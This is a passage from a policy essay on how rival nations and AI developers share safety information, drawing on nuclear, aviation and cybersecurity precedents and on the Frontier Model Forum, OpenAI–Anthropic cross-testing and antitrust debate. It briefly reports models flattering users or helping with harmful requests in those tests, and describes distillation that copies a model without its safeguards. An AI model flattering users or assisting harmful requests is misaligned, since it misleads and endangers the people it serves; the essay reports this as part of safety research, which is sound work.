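Fear of proliferation is an alternative explanation, but it fits Pakistan better than Russia. The treaty did not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, and American help could have looked like a reward for its tests. Officials raised similar concerns about China's dealings with other countries. The warhead exchange with Russia went ahead even though Russia agreed in 1995, over American objections, to complete a nuclear reactor for Iran.

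Domestic politics explains the end of the Chinese programme better than complexity does. The Cox committee's accusations made contact with Chinese weapons scientists politically damaging, even when it concerned protecting nuclear material, which was much less sensitive than warhead design. Politics explains less about 1994 and 1995, when officials had already narrowed the programme. Their fear of espionage is consistent with Ding's argument that low trust blocks complex transfers.

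Ding's argument is harder to reconcile with the history of contact. By 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting one another for more than a decade, while the American and Russian laboratories had held regular exchanges for about two years. Ding could reply that a few visits by senior scientists are no substitute for engineers working together, as the Americans and Russians had done in the 1988 experiment. Reciprocity may also explain the difference, since the Soviet Union and the United States had opened their test sites to each other, but the United States had not returned China's invitation.

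Russia was also closer to the United States in nuclear experience. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China. Hecker says the laboratories collaborated with Russia as peers, but China would clearly have had more to learn. A sender risks less when the recipient already knows most of what the sender might reveal. The state of Russia's nuclear complex after the Soviet collapse also alarmed American officials, which made the benefit of helping unusually large.

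Four cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, particularly since the United States was the sender in all of them. The only transfer of basic technology took place in the early 1960s, before the treaty existed, so simplicity isn't its only difference from the other three. Hecker and his colleagues suspected by 1994 that Russia had helped China with permissive action links, although the two countries' weapons institutes had resumed working together only in 1992, after three decades of separation. If the suspicion is right, help with complex technology may need less preparation than Ding supposes, though the Soviet Union had trained and equipped many of China's early nuclear scientists.

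### What resembles a simple lock in AI?

Ding extends his argument to AI, where a leading country may again want a rival's systems to be safer without strengthening the rival. RAND draws two lessons for American dealings with China. The first is that experts should meet now, even if they only discuss areas of agreement, because the United States may need those relationships later. The second is that it may be safer for them to avoid technical work and begin with risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

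RAND is cautious because some AI safety methods also make models more capable or more useful to an unfriendly government. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both better behaved and a better product, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would discover most such methods anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. Brandt and Hecker took nearly the opposite view of nuclear security when they planned exchanges between Stanford University and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. They assumed that China could build whatever equipment it wanted, and they concentrated on possible threats and on what a security system should be able to do. This focus also avoided most concerns about leaking technology.

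Some AI safety measures are simple in Ding's sense. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a rule anyone can understand from one sentence. A list of events that developers should report, or a threshold at which they should stop and investigate, is almost as easy to share. These rules may be difficult to follow, but explaining them reveals little about how anyone's models work.

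Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon are closer to the complex kind. Bucknall and colleagues warn that they can involve secret information about the weapons. Tools for examining a model's internal workings are probably complex too, since using them well takes practice and access to the model. Software can include some of the know-how that an engineer would otherwise have to provide in person. But a government that receives finished software from a rival faces the same problem Pakistan did. Bucknall and colleagues also note that a partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in infrastructure that the two sides build together. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols the most promising areas for cooperation.

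Exchanging reporting rules would prove little about either government's intentions, because an untrustworthy government could do it just as easily. But it could still give experts a reason to keep meeting. Official American–Chinese cooperation on nuclear security has broken down, but specialists from the two countries held an unofficial dialogue near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Americans would also have something to learn about incident reporting. According to RAND, all three of the AI regulations China had in early 2025 required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system should work. That would make it easier for both governments to call the exchange mutually beneficial.

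## How do competitors in older industries share safety information?

American policymakers designing an incident-reporting system for AI can draw on several existing US systems. The best known began after TWA Flight 514 crashed in December 1974. Two months earlier, a United Airlines crew had a close call in similar circumstances and told their company, but there was no mechanism for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021).

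The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to trust a programme run by the regulator that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to act as a go-between, and the two agencies set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

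### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then cuts off the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.

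The FAA adds limited immunity for pilots who file a report within 10 days. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years.

NASA received about 400 safety reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023, it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, the Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could mistake in bad weather. After another, the FAA found a discrepancy between two charts and arranged to correct them.

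These examples show that the system gets particular hazards fixed, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger, because pilots choose what to report. The online reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people often wrongly treat the reports as a valid statistical sample. Limited funding has also restricted what NASA can do with the reports. Linda Connell, who ran the system until 2018, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997, and at that time analysts fully processed only about 20 per cent of reports.

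In its rules, the FAA calls filing a report "indicative of a constructive attitude", so it treats filing as a signal of the pilot's attitude to safety. A simple example shows why this signal is weak. Three pilots have each strayed from their assigned altitude. The first values warning others at 4, the second values it at 2, and the third doesn't care. Filing takes effort worth 1. If filing also exposed the pilot to an expected punishment of 2, only the first would file. Confidentiality removes that risk, so the second files too. If the third suspects that the FAA noticed the mistake, immunity might be worth 2, and all three file. NASA then gets three warnings instead of one, but filing no longer distinguishes the pilots. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association acknowledges that pilots sometimes file to gain immunity.

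The reports that the FAA can link to a pilot reveal little about the pilot's character. Admitting a mistake that nobody noticed is good evidence of conscientiousness, but NASA removes the pilot's name from the report. The FAA learns who filed a report only when a pilot presents the returned slip to avoid a penalty, and a pilot who filed purely for that protection has the same slip. This does little harm in aviation, because the FAA has other ways to judge whether pilots are competent. A regulator with few other sources of information about AI developers would lose more under the same arrangement.

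Airlines can also partner with the FAA to run reporting programmes for their own staff. Doing so lets the regulator see employees' mistakes, which is closer to a signal from the company itself. But the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators, so having one does little to distinguish an airline.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry that complying with regulations was not enough and that it should police its own standards. Within six months, industry leaders had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant and report to its chief executive. It also studies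 incidents and sends warnings to its members.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issues licences and can shut a plant down. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors, found that INPO inspected each plant about once every 17 months and relied on pressure from other utilities to get results. INPO sent its reports to members and to an insurer that the utilities sponsored. NRC inspectors had to read the reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

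INPO argued that publicity would make utilities defensive, less candid and concerned only with satisfying the rules. But over two years, the NRC issued about 180 notices of possible safety problems and dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Utilities knew about those problems, and much of the factual information was public elsewhere, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problems might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

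Wallace, a former nuclear executive, credits INPO with large improvements. In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 a typical plant produced 91 per cent and had no such shutdowns. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* also presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. But operators gained three decades of experience over the same period, and the NRC was regulating them throughout, so one can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from INPO.

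The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a more detailed example of the effects of peer pressure. Austin (1988), an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC a confidential letter from INPO's president to the company's board. According to the letter, INPO's inspectors told the chief executive in December 1984 that performance was declining, and a year later they gave the plant the lowest rating. Managers were so defensive about the findings that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. The rating improved slightly in late 1986.

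On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional, and they had told the company's managers first, without success. INPO had criticised the operators' conduct for years, but it learned how serious the problem was only after the shutdown. In December 1987 INPO asked to see the company's internal interviews. Philadelphia Electric refused at first and agreed only when INPO's president insisted. One interviewee described finding everyone in the control room asleep, and others described operators playing video games there.

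Peer review had identified a badly run plant more than two years before the regulator closed it, but had failed to get it to improve. INPO's president then increased the pressure by writing to the company's board, criticising senior managers for letting the operators take the blame, and asking the company to send the letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the insurer. The insurer already required access to every INPO inspection report as a condition of cover.

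Philadelphia Electric remained a member of INPO and kept admitting inspectors throughout, but this doesn't show that it was willing to accept criticism, because leaving would have been difficult for any utility. The blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is a weak source, but the insurer's demand for inspection reports supports his claim. A utility that meant to improve and one that meant to ignore the inspectors both had reason to stay, so membership did not distinguish between them (a pooling outcome).

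Even a request for help was weak evidence that the company would use it. In April 1987 the company's chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of advisers from the industry, but in August the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. INPO learned more from how the company handled requests it could have refused, such as the request for the interviews.

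### Companies that wait for others to share

A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies exchange news of cyberattacks and ways to stop them. In January 2001, 19 technology companies announced a centre for their industry. These companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities, most of which had local monopolies in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists several reasons for companies to withhold information, including antitrust law and the fear that news of an attack will hurt sales or the share price. Members also tend to wait for others to share first, according to Network Computing.

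*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a model of two firms to show that waiting can be rational even when sharing costs nothing. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Each firm would lose 100 from a breach, and the chance of a breach is 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the firm's spending on protection. A firm on its own does best by spending 9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a breach. Its total cost is 19, with 9 in spending and 10 in expected losses.

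If the firms share what they learn, each unit one firm spends also gives the other half a unit of protection. Each firm then needs to spend only 6, because its partner's information supplies the other 3 units. The chance of a breach stays at 10 per cent, and the total cost falls to 16. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending 9, and the firm that withheld its information gets 4.5 units of protection for free.

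| | Cost to the first firm | Cost to the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 16 | 16 |
| Only the second shares | 14.5 | 19 |
| Neither shares | 19 | 19 |

Withholding never leaves a firm worse off, and it saves money if the partner shares. Any worry about lawsuits or publicity makes withholding more attractive. Even if both firms keep sharing, they spend too little, because neither counts the benefit to the other. Their combined costs would be lowest if each spent about 7.5, which would cut the chance of a breach to about 8 per cent.

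Gordon and colleagues found that mandatory sharing always reduces what each firm spends, but that security can rise, fall or stay the same. Security stays the same in the example because a partner's information only replaces the firm's own spending. If the information created a second barrier for an attacker to get past, each firm would spend about 4.5 and the chance of a breach would fall to about 5.5 per cent.

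Security falls when a partner's help makes a firm's own defences no longer worth buying. Suppose a security team is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of a breach from 50 to 10 per cent. If a partner's warnings have already cut the chance to 15 per cent, the team may no longer be worth hiring, and the firm is left with a 15 per cent risk instead of 10. An AI developer that spent less on safety after joining a sharing scheme might be avoiding duplicate work or relying too heavily on its rivals, and its budget alone would not show which.

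*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then compete on price. Investing and sharing can both attract customers, and some of the benefit goes to the other firm. Sharing also risks leaks, but these do a firm less harm when its rival shares too. So when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too.

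In this model, sharing is worth more to larger firms and in industries where customers see the products as close substitutes. That is encouraging for AI, where a few large developers sell similar products. But some of the gain comes from weaker price competition, which means higher prices for customers. Firms also share more when they join a centre one after another, because the first to join commits itself in a way that encourages tacit collusion. One assumption in the model is that sharing makes customers more willing to buy, which is plausible for companies that sell security software but less certain for others.

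Gal-Or and Ghose also mention the idea that a firm can show customers its commitment to security by reporting a breach to a central body. This works only if customers hear about the report, which confidentiality prevents. A firm that expects the breach to become public anyway also has a selfish reason to report it first.

A company's decision to leave a scheme is just as hard to interpret. The company may no longer want to be open, or it may have good reason to think its information isn't safe there. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, saying that CERT had passed the company's information to outsiders, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software from CERT and posted them on a public mailing list. By contrast, NASA reports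 that its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has never revealed a reporter's identity.

### Which conditions does AI share?

The Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry. According to Wallace, 100 plants were cancelled and no new licence was issued for 32 years. AI developers have a similar shared interest in preventing accidents, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so a developer could also gain business from a rival's accident. Suppose a warning would make an accident at a rival 2 percentage points less likely. If the accident would cost the sender 100 through new regulation, sending the warning is worth 2. If the accident would also bring the sender 150 in new business, the sender would gain 50 overall from the accident, so sending the warning costs it 1. Fewer developers will send warnings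 in the second case, but those that do give better evidence that they can be trusted.

A strong regulator and an insurer also backed nuclear self-regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported its co-chairman as saying that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's final report, concluded that government oversight was necessary to reduce the industry's risks enough, but not sufficient by itself. Peach Bottom supports both conclusions. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and AI developers do not depend on a common insurer that reads their inspection reports.

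Nuclear plants also change slowly. An inspection every 17 months makes sense when the plant will be much the same at the next visit, and a warning about a faulty type of valve stays useful for years. A frontier AI developer may release several models between two such inspections. Cybersecurity changes at a pace closer to AI's, but the case for sharing information there rests more on economic models than on measured results.

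Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. One pilot's report is hard to trace among more than 100,000 a year, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and a detailed account of an incident could identify the developer even without naming it. The contributors-only rule proposed by Kolt and colleagues would give developers a reason to join an exchange, but no reason to contribute much. A developer could send something trivial and keep its most useful findings to itself, much as the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model can choose how much to share.

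A scheme modelled on ASRS could instead take reports from AI developers' employees, who lose less than the company does when they report a problem. They would need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator. In a survey shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, 46 per cent of crew members thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. A developer's decision to join voluntarily, rather than the employees' reports, would be the costly signal of openness. If the developer could not see or block what its staff sent, joining would be riskier the more it had to hide. The signal would last only until a law or an insurer made every developer join.

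## What do AI developers share with one another?

Frontier developers in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, under a voluntary scheme announced on 28 March 2025 (*FMF Information Sharing*). Some members have also tested each other's models and made plans for a joint standards body. Whether any of this shows that a developer can be trusted depends partly on whether one that planned to exploit its rivals would have refused to take part.

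### What the Forum's agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement took about a year to prepare. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to set up legal protections. It first tried out sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Members risked almost nothing in that first exchange, since even an untrustworthy developer will share what it is about to publish.

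Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that all six of the Forum's members had joined what he called a voluntary "side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Only members receive the information that other members share. Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with them in training frontier models, is not a member.

An untrustworthy developer would have signed the agreement too, because signing gave it access to other companies' warnings and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not require it to send any of its own.

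The information a member later chooses to share could reveal more about whether it can be trusted, especially when it concerns capabilities of concern. If a developer warned its rivals months before a release that its next model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, it would also reveal how far ahead it was. An untrustworthy developer would wait until the release, when the same warning would reveal nothing new to them.

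In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate purpose or an attack.

The update doesn't name any companies, give the number of reports or describe a case in which a warning led someone to fix a flaw. It would still be accurate if one member had supplied nearly everything and the other five had each sent a token file. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether members must contribute information to receive it, whether contributions include the sender's name, or what happens to a company that breaks the limits on using the information.

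Some of this secrecy is justified, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But NASA publishes the number of aviation reports it receives without identifying any pilot. The Forum could likewise publish how many reports each member sent and how many were about that member's own failures. If members already know these figures, they can judge one another much better than a regulator can.

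The Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Members would then have to decide how much to tell a company that has never shared anything with them.

### A common interest against Chinese competitors

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Forum members were exchanging information about Chinese competitors that copied their models. In this technique, called adversarial distillation, a company asks a rival's model a very large number of questions, in breach of the rival's terms of service, and trains its own "student" model on the answers. Meserole told the subcommittee that the student can acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, criminals can use it without those safeguards to stop them.

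Fewer unsafe copies would improve safety, but the members also had a commercial reason to help each other. A cheap copy of one American model can take customers from every American developer. Suppose a copy would cost each developer 20 in lost sales, and a warning makes successful copying 10 percentage points less likely. Sending the warning then saves the sender an expected 2, even when the copier is targeting a rival's model. If the warning costs 1 to prepare, an untrustworthy developer will send it as readily as a trustworthy one.

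Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each described the problem publicly in February. But to help a rival recognise a copier, a company might have to share more sensitive details, including which accounts it suspects and how it detects them. Sharing these carries some risk, but even a company that wanted to harm its American rivals would want to stop a copier that threatened them all. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of how members would treat each other when their interests conflict.

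### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their findings on 27 August.

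OpenAI found that the Claude models obeyed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions chosen to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models in simulated scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model from both companies except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not have.

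These results are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies. Each company had developed its tests on its own models, which it knew far better than its rival's, and a model may behave differently in an invented scenario than in ordinary use. Before the findings appeared, OpenAI had also released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so some of the faults were in models that customers were already replacing.

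Granting access was not very risky for either company, because the models were already on sale and a competitor could have run many of the same tests as a customer. Each company conceded more by relaxing its safeguards and letting the other publish what it found. Each also showed the other some of its internal test methods.

In early August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies published their test results despite the dispute, which suggests that developers can exchange such results without much trust in each other's commercial conduct.

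An untrustworthy developer would have had good reason to accept the exercise, because it could study a rival's model with fewer safeguards and publicise the faults. It would have hesitated mainly if it expected the rival to find serious faults in its own models that customers and academics had missed. Suppose a trustworthy developer would accept 90 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 60 per cent. An observer who had thought the two types equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance that a participant is trustworthy from 50 to 60 per cent.

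In September 2026 Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers would risk much more by agreeing to this, because a rival would learn what their next product could do and might rush out a competing one or exaggerate a weakness to delay the release. If untrustworthy developers accepted these terms only 20 per cent of the time, and trustworthy ones still accepted 90 per cent of the time, acceptance would raise the observer's estimate of the chance that a developer is trustworthy from 50 to 82 per cent. But trustworthy developers might refuse too, just as many trustworthy players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment would not risk the largest stakes.

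### The planned standards body

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI in July 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing such a body before Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

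According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the proposed body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside organisations that test models before release and set guidelines for reporting incidents. It would also define what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

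The companies' model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would start with neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, although the companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could presumably leave, unlike a nuclear utility that depended on its industry's insurer.

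According to 李's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. 李 writes that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first.

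SAFA would probably not evaluate Meta or most open-source developers at first, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will make it harder for competitors, particularly open-source developers, to help set standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one just to answer public concern.

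An untrustworthy developer would want to be among SAFA's founders. It could press for rules that were easy for it to meet and expensive for smaller competitors, and it would gain a reputation for responsibility before the rules were settled. But it might refuse a particular rule, such as a duty to give incident records to an auditor it had not chosen. SAFA could therefore produce useful evidence about its members once it has demanding rules that they can't easily weaken. Its independence is already a concern because Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

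The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information. No launch had been confirmed by early December. By then the signatories of the White House accord, including all three companies, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They may therefore have to choose auditors before SAFA decides who is qualified.

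The three companies have not made all the same commitments. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which governments and developers promise early warnings and common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Unlike the accord that all six signed, the call at least distinguishes between companies. But nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced, so an untrustworthy developer could also have signed. Google may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to what it would do with a rival's warnings.

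### When sharing starts to look like collusion

Competitors that cooperate on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, the statement covered technical information about attacks, such as threat signatures and defensive measures. The agencies thought companies could share this information with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. They did not give the same assurance about information on prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

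The table below applies this distinction to AI. The entries on jailbreaks, incidents, capabilities, standards and pace follow the Mondaq analysis, but the entry on suspected copiers is an inference.

| What developers might share | What it resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, signs of an attack and defences | Cyber-threat data | Each company can protect its models and still compete |
| Reports of incidents and misuse | Cyber-threat data | The facts help others prevent harm, provided that product plans stay out |
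| Accounts suspected of copying models | Partly both | The accounts reveal a threat but also customers, and a joint refusal to serve them could look like a boycott |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Partly both | A safety warning may also describe a coming product |
| Technical standards | Partly both | A standard can make models safer or keep competitors out |
| Release dates, training budgets or the pace of development | Collusion | An agreement could limit what companies make and when they sell it |

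The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, includes information that could be legally difficult to share as well as commercially sensitive. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for adversarial distillation.

Current and former antitrust officials doubt that AI developers need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep others out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought that current law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.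 His department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety collaboration is already legal and that companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe.

According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. A large developer could profit from rules that burden newcomers and from permission to coordinate with its main rivals, whether or not it cared about safety. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might need the same permission. Asking for both is therefore poor evidence of either good or bad intentions.

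Supporters of an exemption have proposed different versions. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety standards. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed one for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a much broader request from AI companies for an exemption that would let them slow development together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said in September that his company, Google and Anthropic could coordinate on safety without a waiver.

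Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still debating what else to put in that bill at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Banks and Schiff's exemption mostly covers subjects close to cyber-threat data, so it would mainly protect exchanges that officials already consider lawful.

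An exemption could still be worth having. Guidance explains how the agencies intend to use their discretion, and it may persuade a court, but it doesn't stop private parties and state governments from suing. An exemption would reduce the risk of such lawsuits, although sharing under it would be a weaker signal, as with any safe harbour.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance how it would treat a particular plan. The antitrust agencies are also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber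 of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

One panellist cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. A developer would therefore have difficulty justifying an agreed slowdown on safety grounds alone. Another panellist noted that industries have often adopted anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller was more optimistic about other kinds of joint work. He writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow developers to work together more than the argument over a waiver suggests.

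Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the kind of agreement the panel had discussed. Developers would commit to common limits on their models until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki did not suggest a first limit. Companies would also have to agree on the test text, because the same model scores differently on different texts.

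An untrustworthy developer might sign this agreement and keep training in secret, unless the others could inspect its models. Even if nobody could cheat, joining would be weak evidence of concern for safety. Suppose that delaying a release costs a developer 10 if it acts alone, because its customers go elsewhere, but only 2 if all its competitors delay too, and that the improvement in its reputation is worth 3 either way. A developer that cares nothing for safety will join the common delay but won't delay alone, so delaying alone gives rivals much better evidence of what a developer values. The higher cost of delaying alone is also a reason to doubt Kanter's view that companies don't need to coordinate, at least when the danger comes from the pace of development.

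## What do AI developers show regulators and outside evaluators?

A developer that would never show its training records to a competitor might show them to a regulator or an independent tester. Laws in California and the European Union already require some disclosure of this kind, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. Developers have also promised access that no law requires, and have sometimes provided it. Going beyond the legal minimum is better evidence that a developer can be trusted than complying with it, as long as outsiders can tell what the law requires.

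### What developers must report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers only serious failures, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The report can be short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists its contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

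Large developers must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn about. They send summaries of their risk assessments every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law firm Sidley Austin notes that the state must set up a confidential channel for these summaries.

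The public can't obtain either kind of report through California's public records law. But the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack. A developer in a dispute with the federal government therefore can't be sure that California won't pass on its incident reports. The exemption from public records requests is also much weaker than a safe harbour, because the attorney general can both read the reports and enforce the law.

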